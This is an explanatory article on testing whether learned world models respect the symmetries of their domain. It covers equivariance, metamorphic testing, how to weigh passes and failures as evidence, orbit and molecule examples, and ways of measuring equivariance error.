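# Testing whether a model's world model respects the true symmetries of its domain

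## What does it mean for a world model to respect a symmetry?

Many domains have symmetries, which are transformations that leave their rules unchanged. Rotating an isolated molecule does not change its energy, and rotating a chess position with no pawns or castling rights by 90 degrees does not change who is winning. A model that has learned how such a domain works should make matching predictions for the original and the transformed case. A symmetry test checks a model by comparing the two predictions, which can be done without knowing the true energy or the true result of the game. Researchers run these tests on game engines, language models, neural networks that imitate physics simulations, models of atoms and video generators.

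### World models and surface correlations

A world model is what a system has learned about the states of a domain and how they change. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world and try out actions in them before acting. The paper finds no consensus today on what a world model is or what it should predict. Its own definition covers only the physical world, which would leave out chess. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a world model more broadly, as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions.

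*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) sorts out inconsistent terminology by dividing world models into explicit and implicit ones. An explicit world model, such as a learned simulator, is a component that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. A user can feed each predicted state back in to simulate a whole course of events. An implicit world model is found in the internal workings of a model that has no such component. For example, a language model trained on lists of chess moves only predicts the next move, but it has an implicit world model of chess if it keeps track of the board to do so. Symmetry tests apply to both forms because they need only inputs and outputs.

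Good predictions may instead come from a surface correlation, a regularity that predicts well in the training data but is not part of how the domain works. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. Two players drop disks into a grid of seven columns until the grid is full, and a predictor picks a column at random, regardless of earlier moves. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, its move is legal in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full, even though the predictor holds no information about the board.

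In their less contrived main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks predicted a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time, but the street map reconstructed from their predictions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The networks' route planning broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

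Real systems may well fall between the two extremes. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, cite work that recovered the state of an Othello board from the internals of a network trained only on move lists, and other work that found collections of learned rules of thumb instead of a clean model.

Accuracy on familiar data cannot settle which explanation is right. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) defines learning a world model as recovering the hidden variables that generated the data, such as the board positions behind a list of moves. Zhang, Chen and Chen point out that solutions can fit the data equally well and still be different functions. Two such solutions must disagree on some other input, and applying a symmetry to familiar inputs is an easy way to produce new ones.

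### Groups, orbits and equivariance

A symmetry is a transformation of a domain's states that leaves its rules unchanged. A domain's symmetries form a group, which is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing. Doing any two members in succession is equivalent to doing a single member, and every member can be undone by another member. The rotations of a square grid by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group of four. The rotations of a molecule form an infinite group.

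The orbit of an input is everything the group can transform it into. Under quarter turns, the orbit of the point (1,0) is (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1), while the orbit of the centre of the grid contains only the centre itself.

What should happen to the output depends on what the output is. Write *f* for the model, *x* for an input and *g* for a transformation from the group. The simple case is invariance, where the output stays the same:

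*f*(*gx*) = *f*(*x*)

The energy of a molecule behaves like this. The forces on its atoms do not, because a force has a direction, and when the molecule turns the forces turn with it. The general property is equivariance, where the output changes in the matching way:

*f*(*gx*) = ρ(*g*) *f*(*x*)

The symbol ρ(*g*) stands for what *g* does to outputs. When *g* is a rotation, ρ(*g*) rotates forces in the same way and leaves energy unchanged. Invariance is therefore a special case of equivariance, as *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues, 2020) explains. A tester who confuses the two and expects forces to stay the same will fail a good model.

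A world model in the explicit sense takes an action as well as a state, and the transformation has to act on both. With *s* for the state and *a* for the action, the condition is

*f*(*gs*, *ga*) = *g* *f*(*s*, *a*)

In *Learning Symmetric Embeddings for Equivariant World Models*, Park, Biza and colleagues (2022) use the condition that transforming first and then predicting must give the same result as predicting first and then transforming. Van der Pol and colleagues use a standard control problem, a pole balanced on a moving cart, to show how state and action transform together. In the mirror image, the pole leans the other way and a push to the left becomes a push to the right. When outcomes are random, van der Pol and colleagues require the probability of reaching *s*′ from *s* by action *a* to equal the probability of reaching *gs*′ from *gs* by *ga*.

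### An agent on a grid

Suppose an agent on an unbounded grid can step up, down, left or right. It starts at (1,0) and moves up to (1,1). Rotating everything by 90 degrees anticlockwise sends each point (*x*,*y*) to (−*y*,*x*), so the starting point becomes (0,1), "up" becomes "left", and the arrival point becomes (−1,1). An agent at (0,1) that moves left does arrive at (−1,1), so the true rule respects the rotation in this case. It does so for every position and step, because the rule adds the step to the position, and rotating a sum gives the same result as adding the rotated parts.

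Suppose instead that the model is a lookup table built from a log in which the agent only moved up. It correctly returns (1,1) for (1,0) and "up", and it is also right about later upward moves from any square in the log. But it has no entry for (0,1) and "left", which is the first example rotated by 90 degrees. A learner that generalizes more might have extracted the rule "add one to *y*" from the same log. This rule fits every example but ignores the action, so it relies on a surface correlation. Testing it on the rotated example would reveal the error, because it would still add one to *y* when the agent moves left.

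| Rotation | State | Action | Rotated outcome | Lookup table | "Add one to *y*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1,0) | up | (1,1) | (1,1) | (1,1) |
| 90° | (0,1) | left | (−1,1) | no entry | (0,2) |
| 180° | (−1,0) | down | (−1,−1) | no entry | (−1,1) |
| 270° | (0,−1) | right | (1,−1) | no entry | (0,0) |

The fourth column comes from rotating the model's own prediction in the top row. The tester never uses the grid's rules, only the fact that they are the same in all four directions.

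The test must rotate the action as well as the state, which is easy to forget. If we rotate only the state, the agent at (0,1) moves up to (0,2), which does not match (−1,1), so even the true rule appears to fail.

### Symmetry of the domain, the data and the architecture

The word "symmetry" can refer to a property of the domain, the training data or the model's design, and much confusion about test results comes from failing to distinguish the three.

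A domain symmetry is a property of the domain's rules. The grid has four-way rotational symmetry because a step works the same way in every direction, regardless of what anyone records there. A fixed wall along one side would break the symmetry, unless the wall is part of the state and rotates with everything else.

A data symmetry is a property of the training distribution, in which every example is as likely as its transformed copies. The log of upward moves has no rotational symmetry, although the grid it came from does. For a model trained on that log, the rotated question is out of distribution, meaning that it is unlike anything in training. Augmentation, which means adding transformed copies of the training examples, gives the data a symmetry that it lacked. It does not change the domain, so augmenting with a transformation that the domain does not respect teaches the model something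 false.

A network's architecture guarantees a built-in symmetry for any values of the weights, and hence for any training data. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, have long had this kind of symmetry for shifts of the picture. For a finite group such as the quarter turns, van der Pol and colleagues apply a general recipe to the layers of a network. It transforms the input in every possible way, runs the layer on each copy, undoes the transformation on each output, and averages the results. The resulting layer is exactly equivariant, but the symmetry may still be wrong for the domain. For example, if the recipe is applied to the whole of the rule "add one to *y*", the four steps point in different directions and average to zero, so the agent in the resulting model never moves.

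Networks can also learn an approximate symmetry that wasn't built into them. Park and colleagues trained two small networks to mark the peaks in 10,000 sine waves, a task in which shifting the wave should shift the marks. In both networks, the first layer was an ordinary one with no built-in symmetry. Its weights settled into a pattern close to that of a shift-equivariant layer when the later layers were convolutional, but not when they were ordinary too.

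Passing a symmetry test is evidence about what a model learned only if its architecture allowed it to violate the symmetry. If the architecture guarantees the symmetry, passing shows only that the architecture was implemented correctly.

### The steps of a test

The procedure is short, and the early steps require most of the judgement. The steps below apply it to a model that predicts a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms.

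1. Choose the transformation and the inputs to which it applies. A rotation will do for any isolated molecule. Other symmetries carry preconditions: the quarter turn of a chessboard is only valid when there are no pawns, because pawns move in one direction.
2. State what the output must do. The energy must stay the same and the forces must rotate with the molecule.
3. Sample inputs and transformations. With a small group the tester can run through the whole orbit of each input. With all rotations in space that is impossible, and the tester draws some at random.
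4. Run the model on the originals and on the transformed copies, apply the required change to the outputs for the originals, and compare. The size of the mismatch is the equivariance error, for which there are several competing formulas.
5. Set a tolerance, preferably before looking at the results. Computers round their numbers, so even an exactly equivariant network shows tiny differences.

The tolerance needs more thought with language models. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that the same prompt can produce different responses, and that software and hardware details may cause this even when the model always picks its most probable next word. A sensible tester therefore also runs the untransformed input several times, and counts a difference as a violation only if it exceeds the variation among those runs.

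### Origins in software testing

Software engineers worked out this procedure for ordinary programs well before anyone applied it to world models. They were trying to solve the oracle problem, which is that many programs have no practical test oracle, or means of deciding whether their output is correct. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that computes sines. Few people could say whether −0.5365 is the right value for sin(12). But sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*) for every *x*, so if the program returns different numbers for 12 and π − 12, it has a bug.

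Checks based on identities like this one were already in use when *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) turned the idea into a general method. Chen and colleagues observed that testers learned from the cases that exposed an error but wasted the ones that passed by setting them aside. They proposed using each passing case to generate new ones, and called the method "metamorphic" because the new cases evolve from the old. The property that connects the outputs of the old and new cases is now called a metamorphic relation.

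One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network of two-way links. It is hard to confirm that a path is the shortest on a large network, but swapping the start and the end must leave the distance unchanged. This is a good test because a faulty program searching from the other end will probably make different mistakes and arrive at a different length. Another example is a program that solves systems of linear equations. Reordering the equations must leave the solution unchanged, which is a check of invariance. To check equivariance, we can swap two columns of coefficients, which must swap the corresponding two entries of the solution.

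Metamorphic testing is broader than symmetry testing. Its transformations need not form a group or even be reversible, and its relations can be inequalities. For example, a search engine should not report more results after the user adds a keyword to a query. A symmetry test is the special case in which the transformations form a group and the relation is equality after the tester applies the required change to the output.

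The method has since spread to language models, where exact symmetries are scarce, so testers use looser relations. A survey by Zheng and colleagues covers 93 studies that combine the method with language models. A typical relation is that replacing a word with a synonym should not change whether a model classifies a film review as positive.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) provides the best figures on how much is lost by this loosening. The researchers collected 191 relations from earlier work, implemented 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on three models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4. On average, 18% of the tests found a violation. The researchers then checked 937 violations by hand, and only about 60% were real faults. Most of the others were caused by flaws in the method itself.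 For example, an automatic rewording can change the meaning of a sentence, in which case the model is right to change its answer.

Rotating the grid carries no such risk, because the relation follows from the rules of the domain. This is the main advantage of true symmetries over paraphrases and synonyms.

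## What does passing or failing a symmetry test show?

When the symmetry is exact, a single failure proves that the model made a mistake, although it doesn't reveal the cause. A pass proves much less, because many wrong models also respect the symmetry. It should count for more when a wrong model would have been unlikely to pass.

### A failure proves an error without locating it

Suppose a chess engine puts White's chance of winning at 70% in a position with no pawns or castling rights, and at 40% after a quarter turn of the board. The true value is the same in both cases and the estimates differ by 30 points, so at least one must be off by 15 points or more. The test does not show which one, and both may be wrong.

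*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) builds a general method on this argument for models that outperform people, where nobody can check the individual answers. It relies mainly on rules that hold without exception, so every violation is a real mistake, though this means finding fewer mistakes. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) notes that optimization is one of the few fields with an endless supply of such rules, because mathematicians can prove them in advance. Violating one of these rules proves there is an error, given a set of explicit assertions about the problem.

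Finding the cause is harder. In the early twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a scientific hypothesis yields predictions only in combination with background assumptions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains. A failed prediction therefore shows that something in the combination is false, but not which part. When Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory, they kept the theory and blamed an unknown planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its calculated path, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but this time Newton's theory was wrong.

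A model can fail a symmetry test for several reasons. It may rely on a surface correlation, or it may have a mostly sound world model but handle an unfamiliar kind of input badly. The test code may also be wrong, for example if it rotates the planets' positions but not their velocities. If the domain doesn't have the symmetry, the model may not have made an error.

Research on planetary orbits shows how hard the causes can be to separate. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. But when the researchers trained it further to predict the gravitational forces on the planets, it did badly.

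Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed part of the problem to the input format. The original experiment divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and gave each bin a random code, which training then adjusted. The network never learned an accurate map of the bins' positions, and a circle around the sun broke into four clumps in its codes. A network like this could fail a rotation test because of its poor map, even if it had a correct force law.

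In this case the model had a bad map and also lacked a force law, and one failed test could not have distinguished the two problems. When Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with plain coordinates in a simplified version of the task, the network still did not learn forces. It fitted an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continued the curve. It learned forces only when they cut its input to the two most recent positions.

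Failing a symmetry test does not show that a model has no world model. A chess engine that misjudges one rotated position in ten thousand may have an accurate world model of nearly everything else in the game. The failure refutes only the claim that the engine is right everywhere. To conclude anything stronger, the tester has to look at how large and how frequent the failures are.

### A pass leaves many wrong models standing

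If a model passes an invariance test for every input and every transformation, its output depends only on which orbit the input belongs to. The symmetry does not restrict what the model predicts for different orbits.

A model can pass a symmetry test and still be wrong. Suppose it must label each square of a four-by-four grid as safe or unsafe, and the true labels look the same after a quarter turn. There are 2^16 = 65,536 ways to label the grid. Quarter turns group the 16 squares into four orbits of four, and a labelling that respects the rotation must give every square in an orbit the same label, so only 2^4 = 16 labellings pass. The test rejects 99.98% of the possible labellings, but 15 of the 16 that pass are still wrong, including one that mislabels every square.

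Philosophers call this kind of gap contrastive underdetermination, meaning that evidence that supports one theory may support others equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. We know that the shopper did not buy six oranges, but we cannot tell whether they bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

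Models of atoms can also pass a symmetry test and still be inaccurate. Any formula that calculates a molecule's energy from the distances between its atoms passes every rotation test, because rotation doesn't change the distances. The Lennard-Jones formula, a simple textbook rule for the energy of a pair of atoms, passes even for substances it describes badly. A model that returns the same energy for every molecule also passes.

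### How much a pass should change our minds

A pass is evidence that a model learned the intended world model if such a model is more likely to pass than one that relies on surface correlations. The likelihood ratio, the probability of a pass in the first case divided by the probability in the second, measures the strength of this evidence. Multiplying the prior odds that the model learned the intended world model by this ratio gives the odds after a pass.

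Some invented numbers show how much depends on the rivals. Suppose that before the test we give a probability of 0.3 to the intended world model and 0.7 to surface correlations. Suppose also that a model of the intended kind passes 95% of the time. The figure is below 100% because a learned model is slightly imprecise and may sometimes exceed the tolerance. If a surface model passes only 10% of the time, the probability of the intended model after a pass is

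(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.10) = 0.285 / 0.355 ≈ 0.80

Now suppose the developers augmented the training data with rotated copies. A surface model can learn to treat rotated copies alike without learning anything else about the domain, and it might now pass 90% of the time. The result becomes

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.90) = 0.285 / 0.915 ≈ 0.31

The pass barely changes the probability from its starting value of 0.3. If the symmetry is built into the architecture, the pass doesn't change the probability at all, because every model with that architecture was certain to pass.

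| How the model came by the symmetry | Chance that a surface model passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of the intended model after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special measures | 0.10 | 9.5 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Augmentation | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Built-in symmetry | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | cannot happen |

The last column shows that augmentation also makes a failure weaker evidence about the kind of model being tested. A failure still proves an error, but when surface models rarely fail, failures are a poor way to identify them.

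How much we can learn from a pass depends mainly on how often surface models also pass, which is hard to know. We could estimate that rate by running the same test on models we know to be crude, such as a small network trained on a few summary features of each input.

Repeating the test with new rotations adds little evidence if the same models pass every time. Suppose that surface models pass 10% of the time because one in ten of them uses only distances. Those models pass every rotation, and the other nine in ten fail the first one. After the first pass, another hundred passes add nothing, whereas a handful would bring near certainty if each rotation were independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9.5. Getting more evidence requires testing a different symmetry or comparing the model's answers with some correct ones.

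The philosopher Deborah Mayo reaches a similar verdict in *Severe Testing* (2025) without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. In her account, data support a claim only if the claim agrees with them and has passed a severe test, meaning one it would very probably not have passed so well if it were false. With the numbers above, a false claim to have learned the intended world model would fail 90% of the time without special measures, 10% of the time after augmentation, and never with a built-in symmetry, so only the first test comes close to being severe.

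Mayo objects to using likelihood ratios alone, because they compare two hypotheses that may both be wrong. In an example she discusses, seeing a white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it favours "90% of swans are white" by an infinite ratio, yet it does almost nothing to establish the figure of 90%. A tester makes the same mistake by comparing the intended world model with one weak rival, such as a lookup table. The 0.7 in the calculation has to cover every wrong model, including the symmetric ones, and the pass rate has to be an average over all of them. I would therefore trust the direction of the result more than its exact value.

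Results for models with a built-in symmetry need careful interpretation, because the design itself can guarantee a pass. *Certified World Models* (2026) describes a rotation-equivariant network, meaning one with rotational symmetry built in, that learned to predict a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block across a flat surface. It was trained only on scenes within 50 degrees of a reference orientation. Its error over ten-step predictions was the same at every orientation, but it could not have varied, because the researchers produced the other orientations by rotating the same held-out scenes. The informative findings are that networks without the built-in symmetry got worse outside the training range, and that the equivariant network was about as accurate as they were within it.

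Testing for a built-in symmetry is pointless, but the symmetry can still be valuable because accuracy at one orientation carries over to all the others. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) finds that a built-in symmetry lets a world model learn from far fewer interactions, provided that the domain has that symmetry.

### Some symmetries exclude more than others

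The choice of symmetry also affects how many wrong models pass. A central force on a planet moving around a fixed sun acts along the line between them, and its strength depends only on how far apart they are. Every central force law passes a rotation test, whether the force weakens with distance, grows with it or oscillates.

In their orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues summarized the network's force predictions using symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is one of the two masses. The search could use only the masses and the distance between them, so rotating a solar system doesn't change the force any of the formulas gives. All five would therefore pass a rotation test of the force's strength, even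 though none resembles Newton's law.

Stretching is a more demanding transformation because it acts on time as well as space, so it transforms whole trajectories. Suppose the sun pulls the planet with an acceleration of *k*/*r*^*n*, where *r* is the distance between them and *k* sets the strength of the pull. For Newtonian gravity, *n* is 2. We can work out which stretched trajectories obey the same law.

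1. Multiply all lengths by λ and all times by τ. If the planet was at position *x*(*t*) at time *t*, the stretched trajectory is *y*(*t*) = λ*x*(*t*/τ).
2. A velocity is a length divided by a time, so velocities change by a factor of λ/τ. Accelerations divide by time once more and change by λ/τ².
3. The force law separately dictates the acceleration at the new position. The distance is λ times as large, so the acceleration must be λ^(−*n*) times as large.
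4. The stretched trajectory obeys the law only if these factors agree, which means that λ/τ² = λ^(−*n*).
5. Rearranging gives τ² = λ^(1+*n*), and therefore τ = λ^((1+*n*)/2).

For the inverse-square law, τ = λ^(3/2). This relation underlies Kepler's third law, in which the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of the orbit's size. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Discovering Periodic Orbits in the Gravitational Three-Body Problem* (2026) gives the same scaling for three bodies that attract one another. Other power laws require other exponents, as the table shows for a fourfold stretch.

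| Strength of the force | *n* | Exponent (1+*n*)/2 | Times multiply by | Speeds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| proportional to *r*, like a spring | −1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| constant | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| proportional to 1/*r* | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| proportional to 1/*r*² | 2 | 3/2 | 8 | 1/2 |
| proportional to 1/*r*³ | 3 | 2 | 16 | 1/4 |

To run the test at exponent 3/2, the tester asks the model where a planet will be after one time step. The tester then places the planet four times as far from the sun, halves its velocity, and asks where it will be after eight steps. The second predicted position should be in the same direction from the sun as the first and four times as far away. Among power laws, only the inverse-square law passes this test.

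The test can separate models that agree perfectly on familiar data. Suppose *k* is 1 and a planet starts at distance 1 with speed 1, moving at right angles to the direction of the sun. Every law in the table gives an acceleration of 1 at that distance, so the planet follows the same circle under all of them, and predicting this orbit correctly doesn't favor any one law. In a stretched version of the orbit, the planet starts at distance 4 with speed 1/2. Staying on a circle then requires an acceleration of speed squared over distance, which is 1/16. The inverse-square law gives exactly that, but the 1/*r* law gives 1/4, which pulls the planet inside the circle.

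The spring law and the inverse-square law both produce closed elliptical orbits. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) uses them as the two candidates in a case study and chooses between them with a likelihood-ratio test. Stretching an orbit distinguishes the two laws, because an orbit four times as large takes the same time to complete under the spring law but eight times as long under the inverse-square law.

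The test would also reject all five formulas from the orbit experiment. Three do not contain the distance, so for given masses they describe a constant force, which requires an exponent of 1/2. The other two contain the distance inside a sine, and no exponent works.

A test that only stretches by a factor of 4 would still miss an inverse-square law with an added ripple that repeats whenever the distance quadruples. Also stretching by 3 rules out such ripples for any continuous central force. But stretching can't reveal a wrong value of *k*. A model in which gravity is twice as strong as it should be passes every time, and detecting the error requires comparing the model's output with at least one correct answer.

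*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports a check based on the same relation. The researchers extracted frequencies from a network trained on simulated orbits and compared them with the sizes of the orbits. The inverse-square law implies a slope of −1.5 when frequency is plotted against size on logarithmic axes, and they found −1.4991. Within the range of sizes seen in training, a network could match the slope this closely by interpolating between familiar orbits. Orbits well outside that range would be a stricter test.

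### What the test adds to accuracy

One argument for symmetry tests is that the usual alternative, measuring accuracy on held-out examples from the training distribution, is weak. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on such examples.

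One example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days *D* a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early data determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.5 with *D* = 5 and β = 0.35 with *D* = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day. Yet in a population with no prior immunity, the 5-day disease peaks with about 23% of people infected at once, and the 20-day disease with about 58%. In D'Amour and colleagues' own simulations, models that fitted the early data identically predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

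A pass or failure on a symmetry test applies only to the trained network that was tested, because networks trained the same way can behave differently on unusual inputs. In one study, researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. On the standard test images, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation between networks of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, accuracy averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Conclusions about an architecture or training method therefore require training and testing several networks.

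A model that predicts more accurately does not necessarily represent the mechanism better. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, networks given 100 past positions predicted orbits more accurately than networks given two, because they fitted an ellipse, a method that is less sensitive to noise. But only the networks given two positions encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly in their internal activity.

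Symmetry tests can reveal differences that accuracy scores miss, because they can check inputs that no test set covers. They are most useful where correct answers are hard to get or where no person can supply them. Fluri and colleagues note that it is hard to prove a model consistent on all inputs for most properties, but one counterexample is enough to prove it inconsistent.

Where correct answers exist, symmetry tests work best alongside them. In experiments on language models, Cho and colleagues found that tests with labelled answers detected more faults overall, but metamorphic tests caught some faults that the labelled data had missed and required no human labour. Symmetry tests can also reduce the number of labels needed. In the four-by-four grid, labels alone would have to cover all 16 squares, but if a model passes the rotation test, checking one square in each of the four orbits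 is enough.

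## How is a departure from symmetry measured?

Researchers calculate equivariance error with several formulas, and a poor one can rank an untrained network above a perfectly equivariant one.

### Comparing an input with one transformed copy

The simplest measure needs two runs of the model, one on an input *x* and one on a transformed copy *gx*. The relative error is

‖*f*(*gx*) − ρ(*g*)*f*(*x*)‖ / ‖ρ(*g*)*f*(*x*)‖

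The double bars stand for the length of a vector, or the absolute value of a single number. Suppose a model predicts a force of 2 units east on an atom. After an anticlockwise quarter turn of the molecule, the predicted force should be 2 units north. If the model instead predicts 2 units north and 0.1 units east, the gap has length 0.1 and the relative error is 5%.

A common score for classifiers is consistency, the share of inputs whose top label stays the same after the transformation. This misses changes in confidence. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, instead average the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a two-label classifier gives its top label a probability of 0.9 before a rotation and 0.6 after, consistency is unaffected, but the divergence is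 about 0.23.

The formula can give a wrong result even when both runs are fine, if the tester has chosen the wrong ρ(*g*). *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) gives the example of a filter that detects changes in brightness from left to right. Turning the picture upside down moves the filter's responses to the opposite side and flips their sign, because a change from dark to bright becomes one from bright to dark. A tester who expects the responses to move but not change sign will report a large error for a filter that follows the symmetry exactly.

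### The spread over an orbit

A comparison of two outputs depends on which transformation the tester happened to draw and which orientation counts as the original. Using the whole orbit removes both problems. For each transformation *g*, the tester runs the model on *gx* and then undoes the transformation on the output:

*z*(*g*) = ρ(*g*)⁻¹ *f*(*gx*)

An equivariant model gives the same *z* every time. For any other model the values scatter around their mean μ, and the spread is their variance:

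spread = average over *g* of ‖*z*(*g*) − μ‖²

Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, use the square root of this quantity. They prove that for a continuous model it is zero only if the model is equivariant over the whole orbit. They also give a shortcut for computing the spread under rotations and other transformations that preserve length, where it equals the average of ‖*f*(*gx*)‖² minus ‖μ‖².

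Suppose a model predicts the energy of four rotated copies of a molecule as 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0, while the true energy is 3.0. The squared errors are 1.00, 0.81, 1.21 and 1.00, so the mean squared error is 1.005. The mean prediction is 2.0, which is wrong by 1.0 and accounts for 1.000 of the total. The predictions differ from their mean by 0, 0.1, −0.1 and 0, and the average of the squares of these differences is 0.005, which is the only part of the error that a symmetry test detects.

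The two parts always add up in this way. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, prove that if the domain has the symmetry, then

mean squared error = (error of the orbit mean)² + spread

They divide the spread by the whole loss, the quantity that training reduces, and call the result the percentage of the loss that comes from equivariance error. In the example it is 0.5%. For other convex losses, such as the usual one for training classifiers, they define the symmetry part as how much the loss would fall if the orbit mean replaced the individual outputs.

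| Outputs for four copies (truth 3.0) | Mean squared error | From the orbit mean | From the spread | Share of loss from the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 1.005 | 1.000 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 | 100% |
| 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0% |

The model in the second row is the first model with 1.0 added to every output. Its loss is about 200 times lower, but its spread is the same. Domina and colleagues prove more generally that adding any equivariant function to a model leaves the spread unchanged. The spread's share of the loss rises from 0.5% to 100% only because the other errors have gone. An excellent model can therefore have a higher share than a model with large errors of other kinds.

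Unlike the spread, the share also requires knowing the correct answers. Even without them, the spread gives a lower bound on the mean squared error over the orbit. A tester who knows nothing about the true energy can conclude from the first row that the model's typical error is at least √0.005, or about 0.07. A simple repair is to replace each output with the orbit mean, but this removes only the spread, so the loss would fall from 1.005 to 1.000.

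If the four copies are the complete group of quarter turns, the spread is exactly 0.005. If they are a random sample of all rotations, 0.005 is an underestimate, because the mean of a sample is always closer to the sampled values than the true mean is. Shen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying by *N*/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of copies, which gives 0.0067 here. They found that five to ten rotations were usually enough for their molecular networks, whose outputs change smoothly as the input turns. A model that goes wrong only at a few isolated orientations would need many more.

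### The Lie derivative

For continuous symmetries such as rotations and shifts, we can also ask how fast the output starts to go wrong as the transformation begins. Write *g*ₜ for a rotation by a small angle *t*. The Lie derivative is the rate of change

ℒ*f*(*x*) = d/d*t* [ρ(*g*ₜ)⁻¹ *f*(*g*ₜ*x*)] at *t* = 0

*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) defines the local equivariance error as the squared length of the Lie derivative, divided by the number of outputs and averaged over the data. Every deep learning library includes software that computes derivatives automatically, so calculating this error takes a few lines of code.

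A Lie derivative of zero at one input is little evidence that a function is symmetric. For example, the function *x*² + 1.1*y*² should be invariant under rotation but isn't. On a circle of radius 1, it equals 1 + 0.1 sin²θ at angle θ, and its Lie derivative is 0.1 sin 2θ. The derivative is zero at θ = 0, even though a quarter turn from there changes the output from 1 to 1.1. At 45 degrees, the derivative is 0.1. Gruver and colleagues show that a function has the full symmetry if the derivative is zero for every input and every basic direction of transformation. This test covers only transformations that can be built up gradually, starting from no change. Reflections and the quarter turns of a chessboard can't be built up this way, so a tester has to use one of the other measures for them.

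The advantage of a derivative is that it obeys a chain rule, which lets the tester attribute the error to individual layers. For a layer *h* followed by the rest of the network *f*,

ℒ(*f* ∘ *h*)(*x*) = (ℒ*f*)(*h*(*x*)) + d*f* · (ℒ*h*)(*x*)

Here d*f* is the factor by which the later layers magnify or shrink small changes, and each layer contributes its own error multiplied by that factor. These contributions can cancel. If later layers triple one layer's error of 0.2 to 0.6, and another layer contributes −0.5, the network's total error is only 0.1. Fixing a layer that makes a large contribution therefore might not reduce the network's total error.

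### Aliasing and the image classifiers of 2022

Gruver and colleagues applied the measure to 410 trained image classifiers. These included convolutional networks, which are designed to respect shifts of the image, and vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and are not designed to respect shifts. The researchers shifted, rotated and sheared images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

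More accurate classifiers had smaller equivariance errors. Convolutional networks and transformers of equal accuracy did not differ significantly, and many trained transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks. Better training methods and more data reduced the error more than an architectural change intended to protect the symmetry did. In a separate experiment, a transformer fine-tuned on rotated handwritten digits misclassified 1.14% of them, while six networks designed to handle rotation misclassified between 0.68% and 2.28%.

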